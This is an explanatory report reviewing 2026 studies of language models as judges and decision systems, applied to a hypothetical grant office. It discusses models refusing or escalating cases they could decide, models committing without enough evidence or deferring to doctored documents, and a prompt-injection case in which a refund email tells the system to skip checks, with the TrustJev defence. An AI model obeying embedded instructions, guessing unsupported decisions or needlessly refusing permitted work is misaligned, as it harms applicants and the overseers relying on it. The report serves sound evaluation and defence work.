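*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested eight language models that grade texts for anchoring. Each model scored 20 fairly good texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a score supposedly from an earlier review. That score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about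 the text.

The experiment produced 185,271 valid responses from 192,000 attempts. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. For the eighth, Llama-3.1-8B, the difference could be due to chance.

| Model | Change in mean score | Cohen's d | Change in share of texts passing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
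| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Cohen's d divides the change in the mean by the typical spread of the scores. With μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation,

d = (μ_with − μ_without) / √((σ²_with + σ²_without) / 2).

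The absolute value of d ranges from 0.09 to 0.71 among the seven models that shifted. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, has the largest d, but few of its scores crossed the pass mark. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points even though its d is smaller. An office that measured only d would therefore misjudge which model's decisions the earlier score affected most.

The presence of an earlier score sometimes mattered more than its value. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 had a 93% probability of starting its score with a 5 when it saw no earlier score. When it saw one, it almost always started with a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The text that supplied the earlier score also contained an attempt number, and no condition replaced the score with a neutral number, so it is unclear which part of the text caused the change.

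The closest parallel to the earlier refusal comes from a company that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with its rules. Kapetanovic and colleagues had human labels for 441 messages, 222 of which an older model had classified wrongly. GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% of these 222 correctly without the older model's label in the prompt, but only 11.3% with it. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label themselves, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

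Following an earlier label can be reasonable. Nobody told GPT-4.1 that the labels were wrong, and in ordinary work a previous reviewer may have noticed something useful. But if the grant office uses a model to look for mistakes among last year's refusals, the model will probably find fewer mistakes when each file includes the old decision.

### What a warning achieved

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier score. They warned it that the scores and attempt numbers were there for tracking and must not influence the judgment. They also tried asking for a step-by-step analysis of each criterion. The table gives the mean scores for one summary.

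| Prompt | No earlier score | Earlier score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| With warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |

The warning did not reduce the drop. Under the standard prompt, a higher earlier score led to a higher new one, but with the warning, the size of the earlier score made almost no difference.

The warning raised the mean score even when the prompt contained no earlier score to disregard. A tester who ran only the version with the earlier score would have seen the mean rise from 3.817 to 4.043, above the pass mark, and concluded that the warning worked. Testers therefore need to run each prompt both with and without the earlier score.

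The results were better for the 219 messages with labels that the researchers had made wrong on purpose.

| Prompt | Accuracy without the label | Accuracy with the wrong label | Correct answers that switched to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| With warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |
| Step by step | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |

With the warning, the label caused no overall loss of accuracy, though the margin of error is about five points either way. Seven correct answers still switched to the supplied wrong label, so at least seven other messages must have gone from wrong to right for the total to stay the same. If the cases were applications, unchanged overall accuracy would not help someone whose grant became a refusal.

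The warning was also less effective on the 222 messages that the older model had got wrong. Even with the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected 22.5% of them when it saw the old label, compared with 29.7% when it did not. The warning prevented a net loss of accuracy in one test and only part of the loss in another, and it did not help with the numerical scores. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and an office would have to test its own warning on the model it uses. Leaving the earlier decision out of the file is safer when the work allows it.

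### A sympathetic defendant

Models ignore some irrelevant details. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant had been convicted of helping an army that committed atrocities. In some versions he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in others he ridiculed the tribunal. The versions also differed in whether a previous appeal decision supported upholding or reversing the conviction.

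The precedent was legally relevant and the defendant's likeability was not, although a judge could perhaps argue that remorse is evidence of his original intentions. In a regression on the results, the human judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no clear effect on them. A precedent for reversal made GPT-4o about 22 points less likely to uphold the conviction, and sympathy made no significant difference. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favoured upholding his conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, compared with about 40% of the judges.

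Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-4o the better judge, because law students behaved much the same way and experienced judges may have good reasons to depart from strict rules. That argument applies less to a grant office, because its policy lists what may count as evidence.

Newer models were less consistent. Posner and Saran gave four of them the full documents and tested each at two randomness settings. Sympathy had an effect in four of the eight tests. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings and GPT-4.1 did so at one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either setting.

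GPT-4o received summaries of the longest documents, but it received the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs word for word. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising removed the subtle cues about the defendant's character. That doesn't fit their own description of the experiment, in which the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs.

They also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by telling it to take sympathy into account. Sympathy still had no significant effect, but the effect of the precedent disappeared. An instruction about one item can therefore change how a model uses another. If the grant office adds "ignore earlier refusals" to its prompt, it should also check that the model still responds to changes in the income limit.

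### Sources that are wrong or incomplete

A document can also be relevant but wrong. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for instance by repealing it. The models answered with no documents, with the two real acts, and with altered versions in which details such as a date or an exception were changed to point towards a wrong answer.

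| Model | No documents | Real documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. Most of these models did worse than that with the altered documents, even though the prompt allowed them to discount material that seemed misleading. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority. The evidence is weak, because the two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same and Qwen-3 8B did slightly better than Qwen-3 4B, which scored 17.7%.

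In a policy-swap test, this deference would be a strength. But a model that readily accepts an unfamiliar income limit will probably accept a doctored policy too, because a doctored policy may read as well as a genuine one. The office therefore has to control which document the model receives as the policy.

The office's records may also mislead the model by leaving something out. Suppose the office replaced its policy last week but forgot to update its register, which still lists the old policy as in force. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this situation with 48 technical internet standards, each of which a later standard had replaced. Four models had to notice when an answer cited the old standard. They saw the title, date and abstract of both standards, but no statement that one replaced the other.

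For 24 of the standards, the researchers deleted the replacement from the register. The table shows how many of these outdated citations each model caught, depending on how the prompt presented the register.

| Model | No register | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Register headed as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
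| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four models did worse with the incomplete register than with no register. The statement "No replacement recorded" was literally true, but it led them to miss most of the outdated citations.

The warning worked much better here than it did for earlier scores, at least for three of the models, but it also brought back errors that the register had prevented. The test also included 48 older standards that a newer one had amended but not replaced, and the register correctly listed them as in force. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of these without the register, none with the register, and eight again with the warning. Gemini flagged six, none and six. The warned models seem to have discounted the whole register, including its correct entries.

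Giving the model a way to report the problem may help. When Shah and colleagues added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of permitted findings, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations. The other models used it at most three times.

### Evidence that contains instructions

Sometimes the office cannot remove the troublesome material because the same document contains facts the office needs. In Xu and colleagues' refund example, the email containing the instruction to skip the checks also includes the amount, which the software needs to apply the $5 limit.

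The paired test for this case adds the instruction without changing the facts, so the decision should stay the same. A second pair changes the amount from $200 to $3, which should change the decision. Both pairs are necessary because a model that ignored every email would pass the first.

Xu and colleagues designed a decision model, TrustJev, that limits how far evidence can move a decision. Its input includes the text of each option twice. The model processes the first copy using only the policy and that copy's own text. It then uses these first copies to calculate a policy score a_k for each option k and a single evidence budget β for the whole case. No layer of the network lets the evidence reach these copies, and a longer email doesn't shift their positions, so nothing in the email can affect the policy scores or the budget.

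The second copy of each option can also draw on the evidence, and the model uses it to calculate an evidence score e_k. With ē for the average evidence score across the options, the correction to each policy score is

r_k = β × tanh(e_k − ē).

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so every correction lies between −β and β. The final score is z_k = a_k + r_k, and the model normally chooses the option with the highest score.

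Now let m be the lead that the best option has over the runner-up on the policy scores alone. The most the evidence can do is lower the leader by β and raise a rival by β, which reduces the lead by 2β. The final lead is therefore at least

m − 2β.

If m is greater than 2β, the option that the policy scores favour wins whatever the email contains.

The following figures are invented. The last row uses a different policy, under which the company has suspended refunds and sends every request to review.

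| Policy and email | Policy scores (approve, review) | β | Corrections | Final scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 limit, request for $3 | 0, 0 | 8 | +6.1, −6.1 | 6.1, −6.1 | Approve |
| $5 limit, request for $200 | 0, 0 | 8 | −6.1, +6.1 | −6.1, 6.1 | Review |
| $5 limit, request for $200 with an instruction to approve it | 0, 0 | 8 | −2.3, +2.3 | −2.3, 2.3 | Review |
| Refunds suspended, worst possible email | 0, 10 | 3 | +3, −3 | 3, 7 | Review |

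When refunds are suspended, the lead of 10 exceeds 2β, which is 6, so the policy alone determines the decision and no email can secure an approval. Under the $5 limit, the policy alone favours neither option. The lead is 0 and 2β is 16, so the guarantee does not apply. In the third row, the instruction weakens the case for review without overturning it, but the formula would have allowed a stronger effect, so the company has to rely on the model having learned to tell facts from instructions.

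Xu and colleagues trained TrustJev on related versions of the same case, rewarding it for keeping its decision when only an instruction had changed and for changing its decision when a relevant fact or the policy had changed. They also trained it to give one option a policy score more than 2β higher than any other when the policy was sufficient to decide the case, and to give the options nearly equal policy scores when the decision needed facts.

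### How well TrustJev resisted

Xu and colleagues compared a small, 0.6-billion-parameter version of TrustJev with 14 other systems on three tests. In the first, the system decides whether to grant access to someone who may not have the right code. In the second, it performs simple tasks, such as identifying a language, on text that contains conflicting instructions. The researchers built the third, AuthorityEvidenceBench, from authorisation rules whose correct outcomes a program can compute.

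Their main measure, Balance, combines accuracy on ordinary cases, U, with accuracy on attacks, R:

Balance = 2UR / (U + R).

A system that does well on only one of the two gets a low score.

| Test | TrustJev | Best of the other 14 | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access codes | 90.11 | 89.06 | 76.56 |
| Conflicting instructions | 99.44 | 98.87 | 98.83 |
| AuthorityEvidenceBench | 99.46 | 98.59 | 94.96 |

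TrustJev came first each time, by 0.57 to 1.05 points. Its lead over Jev was larger, partly because Xu and colleagues trained TrustJev for these tasks but used Jev without further training.

Small differences in accuracy matter more when an attacker can try repeatedly. In a separate experiment, each case came with 32 attacks. TrustJev answered all 32 correctly in 95.77% of cases, compared with 80.98% for the strongest competitor, a fine-tuned version of the open decision model Kev. On a single attempt, the gap was only 2.18 points. The attacks came from a fixed list, so the experiment did not test how TrustJev would fare against someone who adjusted each attempt after seeing the last reply.

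The design and the training both contributed. On AuthorityEvidenceBench, Balance fell by 4.28 points when the evidence could affect the policy scores. Without the training that distinguishes sufficient policies from those that need facts, the model's rate of correct responses to changed facts was about four points lower.

Xu and colleagues also checked how often the guarantee applied. In every case that the policy alone settled, m exceeded 2β and the option with the highest policy score was correct. But m never exceeded 2β when the decision needed facts. TrustJev still resisted more than 99% of the attacks in those cases, but without a mathematical guarantee.

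They also tested the model on security alerts from nearly ten subsidiaries of a company, with added text meant to change how serious an alert appeared. TrustJev classified 97.65% correctly and Jev 92.56%. The added text led Jev to downgrade 16.53% of the serious alerts, compared with 2.35% for TrustJev. But Jev never upgraded an ordinary alert, while TrustJev upgraded 2.36%, so the better choice depends partly on which mistake harms the company more.

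Even where it applies, the guarantee ensures that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If TrustJev misread the suspension notice and gave "approve" a lead of 10 with a budget of 3, it would approve every request, and no email could change that. An office would need policy-swap tests to discover the misreading.

The guarantee would also rarely help with the hardship grant, because almost every decision depends on the applicant's documents. TrustJev does not distinguish admissible evidence from the rest of the file, so if the office supplied the payslip and the neighbour's letter together as evidence, both could contribute to the correction. The letter contains only a statement that is inadmissible under the policy, not an instruction that the model should resist, so the office would still have to remove the letter or run the case with and without it.

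## Counting decisions made without enough evidence

A single missing-proof variant can show that a model sometimes decides too early, but to measure how often, an office needs a pool of test cases that includes many without enough evidence to decide. It can then compute several rates from the same results, and these can give very different impressions of the model.

### One pool, several rates

Suppose the grant office tests a model on 200 cases. In 140 of them, the policy and the admissible evidence settle the outcome, so those cases are decidable. The other 60 are underdetermined. The model decides 130 of the decidable cases, 117 of them correctly, and escalates the other 10. It also decides 24 of the underdetermined cases, although it should have escalated all 60. The office later obtains the missing facts and finds that 15 of those 24 decisions were right.

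Let n_D and n_U be the numbers of decidable and underdetermined cases, d_D and d_U the numbers that the model decides, and c_D and c_U the numbers it gets right.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Underdetermined cases decided | d_U / n_U | 24/60 = 40.0% |
| Issued decisions made without enough evidence | d_U / (d_D + d_U) | 24/154 = 15.6% |
| Underdetermined cases decided wrongly | (d_U − c_U) / n_U | 9/60 = 15.0% |
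| Decidable cases escalated needlessly | (n_D − d_D) / n_D | 10/140 = 7.1% |
| Accuracy on issued decisions | (c_D + c_U) / (d_D + d_U) | 132/154 = 85.7% |

The accuracy of 85.7% counts the 15 lucky guesses as successes and leaves out the 36 cases that the model rightly escalated, so an office that looked only at this figure would not see how often the model guessed. If the office marked all 24 guesses as errors, accuracy would fall to 117 out of 154, or 76.0%.

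The other 13 errors, in decidable cases, are also unsupported, because the evidence contradicted them. Adding them to the 24 gives 37 unsupported decisions, or 24.0% of all decisions issued. Reporting the two groups separately makes sense because the model should have escalated the 24 cases but only needed to read the file properly in the other 13.

The 15.6% depends on the mix of cases. If the pool had 1,400 decidable cases instead of 140 and the model behaved the same way, it would issue 1,324 decisions, and only 1.8% of them would lack enough evidence. It would still decide 40% of the underdetermined cases, so that rate describes the model better, although with only 60 such cases its 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 53%.

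A model that escalates everything never decides without enough evidence, so the office also needs the rate of needless escalation. It can combine the two by subtraction:

J = P(escalate | underdetermined) − P(escalate | decidable) = 36/60 − 10/140 = 52.9 percentage points.

J is zero for a model that always escalates and for one that never does. Other scores can unintentionally favor such a model. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, set a target of 42 on another score before running an experiment, then found that a program that declined every question would have scored 50.

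Some cases allow more than one good response, so scoring only one as correct can count a good response as an error. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) uses groups of requests that differ in one respect. For example, a routine prescription refill calls for an answer if the file is complete, a question if the dose is missing, and escalation if the patient later mentions signs of an overactive thyroid. In 62 of the 400 cases, several actions are acceptable, but the escalation rates are calculated as if only one were. The study therefore repeats its analysis without such cases, and an office could do the same.

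### Counting only the wrong guesses

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* reports a much lower rate of decisions made without enough evidence than it would if it counted every early decision. It used 50 synthetic patients, each in four versions containing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the recorded facts, so 150 of the 200 files were incomplete. The models had to choose a disease from a fixed list without being told how much of the file was missing.

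In the baseline, Qwen 3.8 27B could either decide or abstain. It named a disease for 93 of the 150 incomplete files, and 23 of these diagnoses were wrong. The headline "unsafe premature decision rate" of 15.33% counts only the 23 wrong diagnoses. Including the 70 correct ones, the model decided 62.0% of the incomplete files.

That 62.0% is an upper limit on the rate of unsupported decisions, because an incomplete file may still contain enough to settle the diagnosis. The data don't label when deciding was justified, so the exact rate is unknown, but the wrong diagnoses give a lower limit. The facts in each file are true, so they are always compatible with the patient's real disease. If the model named a different disease, the evidence had not ruled out the real one, and the diagnosis was unsupported. At least the 23 wrong diagnoses were therefore unsupported, and at most all 93 were, so the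 rate is between 15.3% and 62.0%.

Missing facts may also explain fewer of the errors than expected. Qwen decided 44 of the 50 complete files and got nine wrong, an error rate of 20.5%. Its error rate on the incomplete files it decided was 24.7%.

A second version of the test let Qwen decide, ask for one more fact from the patient's record, or defer to a clinician. Across all 200 files, wrong diagnoses fell only from 32 to 30, while correct ones fell from 105 to 78. Among the incomplete files, wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28. Twenty-five of those 28 came after Qwen had asked for a fact and received it.

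One new fact seems to have made Qwen decide too readily. The grant office could test for this with a file that lacks both the proof of residence and the bank statement. After the model requests the proof and receives it, its reply should still identify the applicant's savings as missing information.

### A credit pipeline without a language model

The reference answers in CACE-Bench, Akhtyamov's simulated credit pipeline, mark which cases are undecidable. Each case needs several kinds of evidence from outside providers, which sometimes fail to respond. If any source needed for the compliance check has not responded, the correct outcome is to escalate. This applied to 3,582 of the 23,000 cases.

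A pipeline that ignored whether its sources had answered decided 55.1% of the undecidable cases. Akhtyamov calls these silent decisions. They make up only 8.6% of all 23,000 cases, so the rate again depends heavily on the denominator. After Akhtyamov added a layer that checks and repairs decisions, the pipeline decided 6.5% of the undecidable cases.

Neither run used a language model, so the silent-decision rates of 55.1% and 6.5% are not evidence about how language models behave. The simulation assumes that the checking layer detects each error with a probability of 0.85 and corrects a detected error with a probability of 0.92, so it repairs about 78% of errors. The rate of false compliance alarms fell from 22.5% to 5.0%, almost exactly as these assumptions imply. The silent-decision rate fell further than they imply, so something else in the simulation must have contributed.

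The same failure could easily occur in a system that does use one. If the residence register is offline, the office's software might pass on an empty field, and the next step might treat it as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Unknown is not normal* (2026), a study of clinical risk scores, recommends keeping "unknown" separate from "absent" throughout the process.

### One-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence

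Xu tested language models as fact-checkers. Each model, or judge, read a claim with evidence that people had collected and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting, or not enough evidence. Directional overcommitment is a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" on a claim labeled "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". When the label is "conflicting", Xu calls this cherry-pick override, because the judge has evidence for both sides and goes with one of them.

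| Judge | One-sided verdicts on 150 conflicting claims | One-sided verdicts on 35 claims without enough evidence | Correct verdicts on 100 clear claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 68% |

Mistral Small 4 has the lowest rate on conflicting claims, but it also did worst on the clear ones and called 18% of them conflicting. Its low rate may partly reflect a general tendency to give that verdict.

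The prompt strongly encouraged the judges to report conflicts. It listed four situations that call for a "conflicting" verdict, told the judges not to treat a conflicting case as a refutation, and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four verdicts, the rates rose to between 59.3% and 64.4%. An office that adds "refer to a person" to its list of outcomes without explaining when to use it is probably closer to the neutral prompt.

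The detailed instructions may have led judges to wrongly call more clear claims conflicting. The number of these errors differed by 2 to 15 per hundred between the two prompts, but Xu gives two opposite directions for the change.

It is also uncertain how many of the one-sided verdicts were mistakes, because nobody has validated the "conflicting" labels. One claim with that label is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but qualifies it for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. That counts as an error, although many readers would consider it a fair answer to the claim as worded.

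Xu began an audit in which two people reviewed the same 20 claims and decided whether the conflict in each should stand. One person picked three claims and the other picked two, with no overlap. They agreed on the remaining 15, or 75%, but people choosing at random at those rates would agree slightly more often:

(3/20 × 2/20) + (17/20 × 18/20) = 0.78.

Cohen's kappa is therefore −0.14. Twenty claims are too few to show that the labels are wrong, and Xu did not complete the audit. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the rates, because both prompts were scored against the same labels. A grant office can write clearer labels than these, since it takes no interpretation to see that 1,650 and 1,870 fall on different sides of 1,800.

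Even the hosting service can affect the result. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through a second provider with the same prompt and claims, and 22% of its verdicts changed. Of the 147 conflicting claims with usable answers from both providers, the model gave one-sided verdicts on 48.3% through one provider and 38.8% through the other. An office should test the service it plans to use.

### Noticing the problem and deciding anyway

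Xu tested whether the judges had missed the conflict. He showed each judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, without its earlier verdict, and asked whether the evidence both supported and refuted the claim. The judge had to quote a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of its 44 failures, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of its 45.

The two models reported a conflict on only 7.5% and 11.6% of the clear claims they had judged correctly, so they were not just agreeing with the question. Xu set aside the results for the other two judges because those judges often failed to recognise conflicts they had reported themselves.

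The judges may have missed the conflicts when they gave their verdicts and noticed them only when asked. Xu therefore ran another test in which the judges listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict with the list available. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, and in 18 of these its list included evidence for the other side. Making the list reduced its rate of one-sided verdicts from 29.3% to 18.0%, but the model also wrongly reported conflicts in 20% of the clear claims, up from 9%.

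Aggarwal found a similar gap between judgement and action in 12 frontier models. The models played an analyst whose client asks about something nobody can know, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. They could answer, search the web or decline. They answered 6.5% of the time when given only the question and 54.0% of the time when also given a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

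In a separate comparison, the models answered 37.6% of the time with a real panel, 36.8% with an entirely invented one and 24.5% with none. Having a panel seems to have mattered more than what it contained. These figures are averages across 12 models that differed widely. Four never answered under any panel, and three answered whether or not they had one.

When the models first had to say whether a question was answerable, they called it unknowable 90% of the time and answered only 0.4% of the questions they had called unknowable. This step worked much better than Xu's lists, perhaps because the models were asked about the decision to answer rather than about the evidence. They never declined a question that the panel answered, so they were not just being cautious.

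Aggarwal's questions differ from the missing-proof case, which a register entry would settle, because no document could settle them. An office could still use the method by adding an official-looking summary with no information about residence to the file and checking whether the model becomes more likely to grant. It could also ask the model whether the file settles every condition before asking for a decision.

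Models handle missing evidence very well when the gap is obvious. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) gave 14 models documents with one value blacked out and asked for that value. The models declined to answer in 96.6% of cases. With the value restored, they answered correctly 99.2% of the time. A program scored the responses, and a check against human labels showed that it tended to undercount how often models declined.

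Nothing in a grant file marks a missing register entry, and the question is whether to pay, not how long the applicant has lived in the area. The office could make the gap easier to notice by asking separately for the months of residence and allowing "not in the file" as an answer.

Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first among the 14 models on the blacked-out documents but tenth on questions about invented people, places and works. Anyone choosing a model to decide cases should therefore not judge it by how well it avoids inventing general facts.

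Results are worse when a model has to work out for itself that it needs more information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) showed 11 models what a patient had said so far and classified each reply as asking for information or recommending self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. When the right action was to ask for information, only 33.5% of replies asked.

That figure may be too harsh. The models had instructions to be brief, safe and action-oriented, which could have discouraged questions. Each reply also received only one label, although it could do several things. In one example, a user says only that they feel dizzy. ChatGPT gives self-care advice and a long list of emergency signs, then asks its questions at the end.

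### Why missing and conflicting evidence need different remedies

Asking for a missing proof of residence will usually let the office decide the case, but asking again for documents that conflict won't. Either someone with the authority to weigh the documents has to decide, or the office has to add a rule to the policy, such as accepting the more recent one.

The office should therefore report the two kinds of case separately. Suppose 40 of its 60 underdetermined cases lack a document and the other 20 contain conflicting evidence. If the model decides 10 of the 40 (25%) and 14 of the 20 (70%), the overall rate is still 40%. Collecting every missing document could prevent at most 10 of the 24 unsupported decisions.

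How the model escalates also matters. If it asks for another payslip in the conflicting-documents variant, it avoids an unsupported decision, but the applicant may wait weeks on a request that won't resolve the conflict. Xu's panel of three older models usually identified the problem correctly, labelling 116 of the 150 conflicting claims as conflicting and only six as short of evidence. It gave one-sided verdicts on the other 28.

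A majority vote among several models can hide a conflict that one of them found. Xu had all three judges' votes for 27 of the panel's one-sided verdicts. In 13 of these, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to take a side. When Xu instead had the panel report a conflict if any judge found one, its rate of one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims fell from 18.7% to 10.0%, but its accuracy on clear claims also fell, from 78% to 67%.

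Some apparent conflicts are updates. In a second test, Xu combined Wikipedia passages from before and after an edit, and the four newer judges gave one-sided verdicts on 24% to 38% of the resulting claims. Some of these verdicts may have been right, because the later passage may have been more up to date. Similarly, two payslips from different months do not conflict if the applicant got a raise, and a policy that specifies which month counts will settle the case.

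### When the right answer is not on the list

*Commit or Abstain?* measured both kinds of error in October 2026. The models it tested read a passage from a US court opinion and chose which of five holdings, or legal conclusions, an earlier case had been cited for. The study added a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, it replaced the correct holding with one from another case, so "none of these" became the right answer.

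The table shows some of the models. Original accuracy is accuracy on the five-option test, and J is the rate at which a model rightly chose "none of these" minus the rate at which it wrongly did so.

| Model | Original accuracy | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right | J (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 43.7 |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | 49.5 |
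| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | 41.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision model) | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | 30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | 16.3 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider were almost equally accurate on the original test, but pplx-decider picked a holding far more often when none of those listed was right. An office that compared only their accuracy would miss this difference. Jev picked a holding least often in these cases, but it also rejected about a quarter of the items that had a correct holding.

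The models had the same passage whether or not the correct option was included, so these figures are not rates of decisions made without evidence. The study also used fairly cheap models and ran those that can reason at the lowest available reasoning setting above none. It can't show how the most capable models of late 2026 would do, particularly with more time to reason.

### Does training reward guessing?

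Kalai and colleagues theorize that models guess because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The grant pool shows how this could happen if a test uses the eventual truth as its reference answer and gives no points for escalation. The model would score 132 out of 200 on such a test. If it had correctly escalated all 60 underdetermined cases, it would have scored 117. If it had guessed in all 60 with the same success rate, it would have scored about 154, so a developer who chose models by this score would prefer the one that always guesses.

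The ranking reverses when "escalate" is the reference answer for underdetermined cases. The model scores 153, a model that escalates all 60 scores 177, and one that guesses on all 60 scores 117.

The theory fits the high rates in several of these studies, but none of them tests it by changing only what training rewards. *Commit or Abstain?* suggests that Jev is more cautious because TypeSafe trained it to return probabilities that match outcomes. But GPT-6 Luna Decisions picked a wrong holding about twice as often as Jev, so being a decision model is not enough to make a model as cautious as Jev.

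Some models make the opposite mistake and decline to decide when they have enough evidence. Before any fine-tuning for the task, the small model Qwen3-8B picked a holding in only 21.8% of the items where none was right, fewer than any other model in the table. However, it also chose "none" for 58.1% of the items with a correct holding. In the clinical study, Qwen 3.8 asked for more information on half of the files that were already complete.

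Training can change whether a model decides without enough evidence. Aggarwal fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 synthetic examples, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model then declined every unknowable market question from the original test. But the improvement disappeared when the required output format left no room for reasoning, and in one run the model answered all 48 unknowable questions. This is a concern for offices that require a one-word decision.

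*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) identifies a set of components, typically about 5% of those in a model, that affects whether the model answers or abstains. The paper describes unsupported answers as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, which fits Xu's finding that judges often recognise a conflict they have overridden.

A simple decision rule trained on the activity of these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default. It also cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. These results come from ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and don't explain why training produced the tendency to answer.

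*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) does not treat every verdict given without evidence as a clear error, because the model may have learned the answer in training. But a model is unlikely to have learned how long a particular grant applicant has lived in the area, and what it learned in training would not count as evidence under the policy anyway.

### The cost of escalating too often

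Needless escalation delays payments to people who qualify and takes up caseworkers' time. In the clinical study, letting Qwen ask or defer prevented or corrected 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses. But Qwen no longer made a correct decision itself in 43 of the 105 cases it had diagnosed correctly, and the study has no labels for when handing a case to a clinician was appropriate.

Too many referrals can also make each one less useful. Hua and colleagues cite research in which hospital staff who received many low-value alerts began to override them. Caseworkers might likewise start approving referred cases without reading them properly.

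The office can compare models by deciding how much worse an unsupported decision is than a needless escalation. *Commit or Abstain?* does this with a factor k. Adapted to the grant office, the cost is

k × (underdetermined cases decided) + (decidable cases escalated).

The model in the 200-case pool has a weighted error total of 24k + 10. Suppose a more cautious version decides only 12 of the underdetermined cases but escalates 40 of the decidable ones, perhaps because the office has raised the confidence threshold. Its total is 12k + 40, which is lower if k is more than 2.5. These totals leave out wrong decisions in decidable cases, some of which the cautious version would probably escalate instead.

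Nobody has measured k for legal research, and *Commit or Abstain?* uses values of 1, 5 and 10 only as illustrations. When k was 1, a cheap decision model on its own did nearly as well as any combination of models. When k was 10, the best approach for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person.

A second model can reduce errors with a more moderate increase in unnecessary referrals to a person. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong holding for 18.4% of the test items reserved for comparing such combinations. When the study accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, the error rate fell to 9.4%. The share of items that went to a person even though a correct holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

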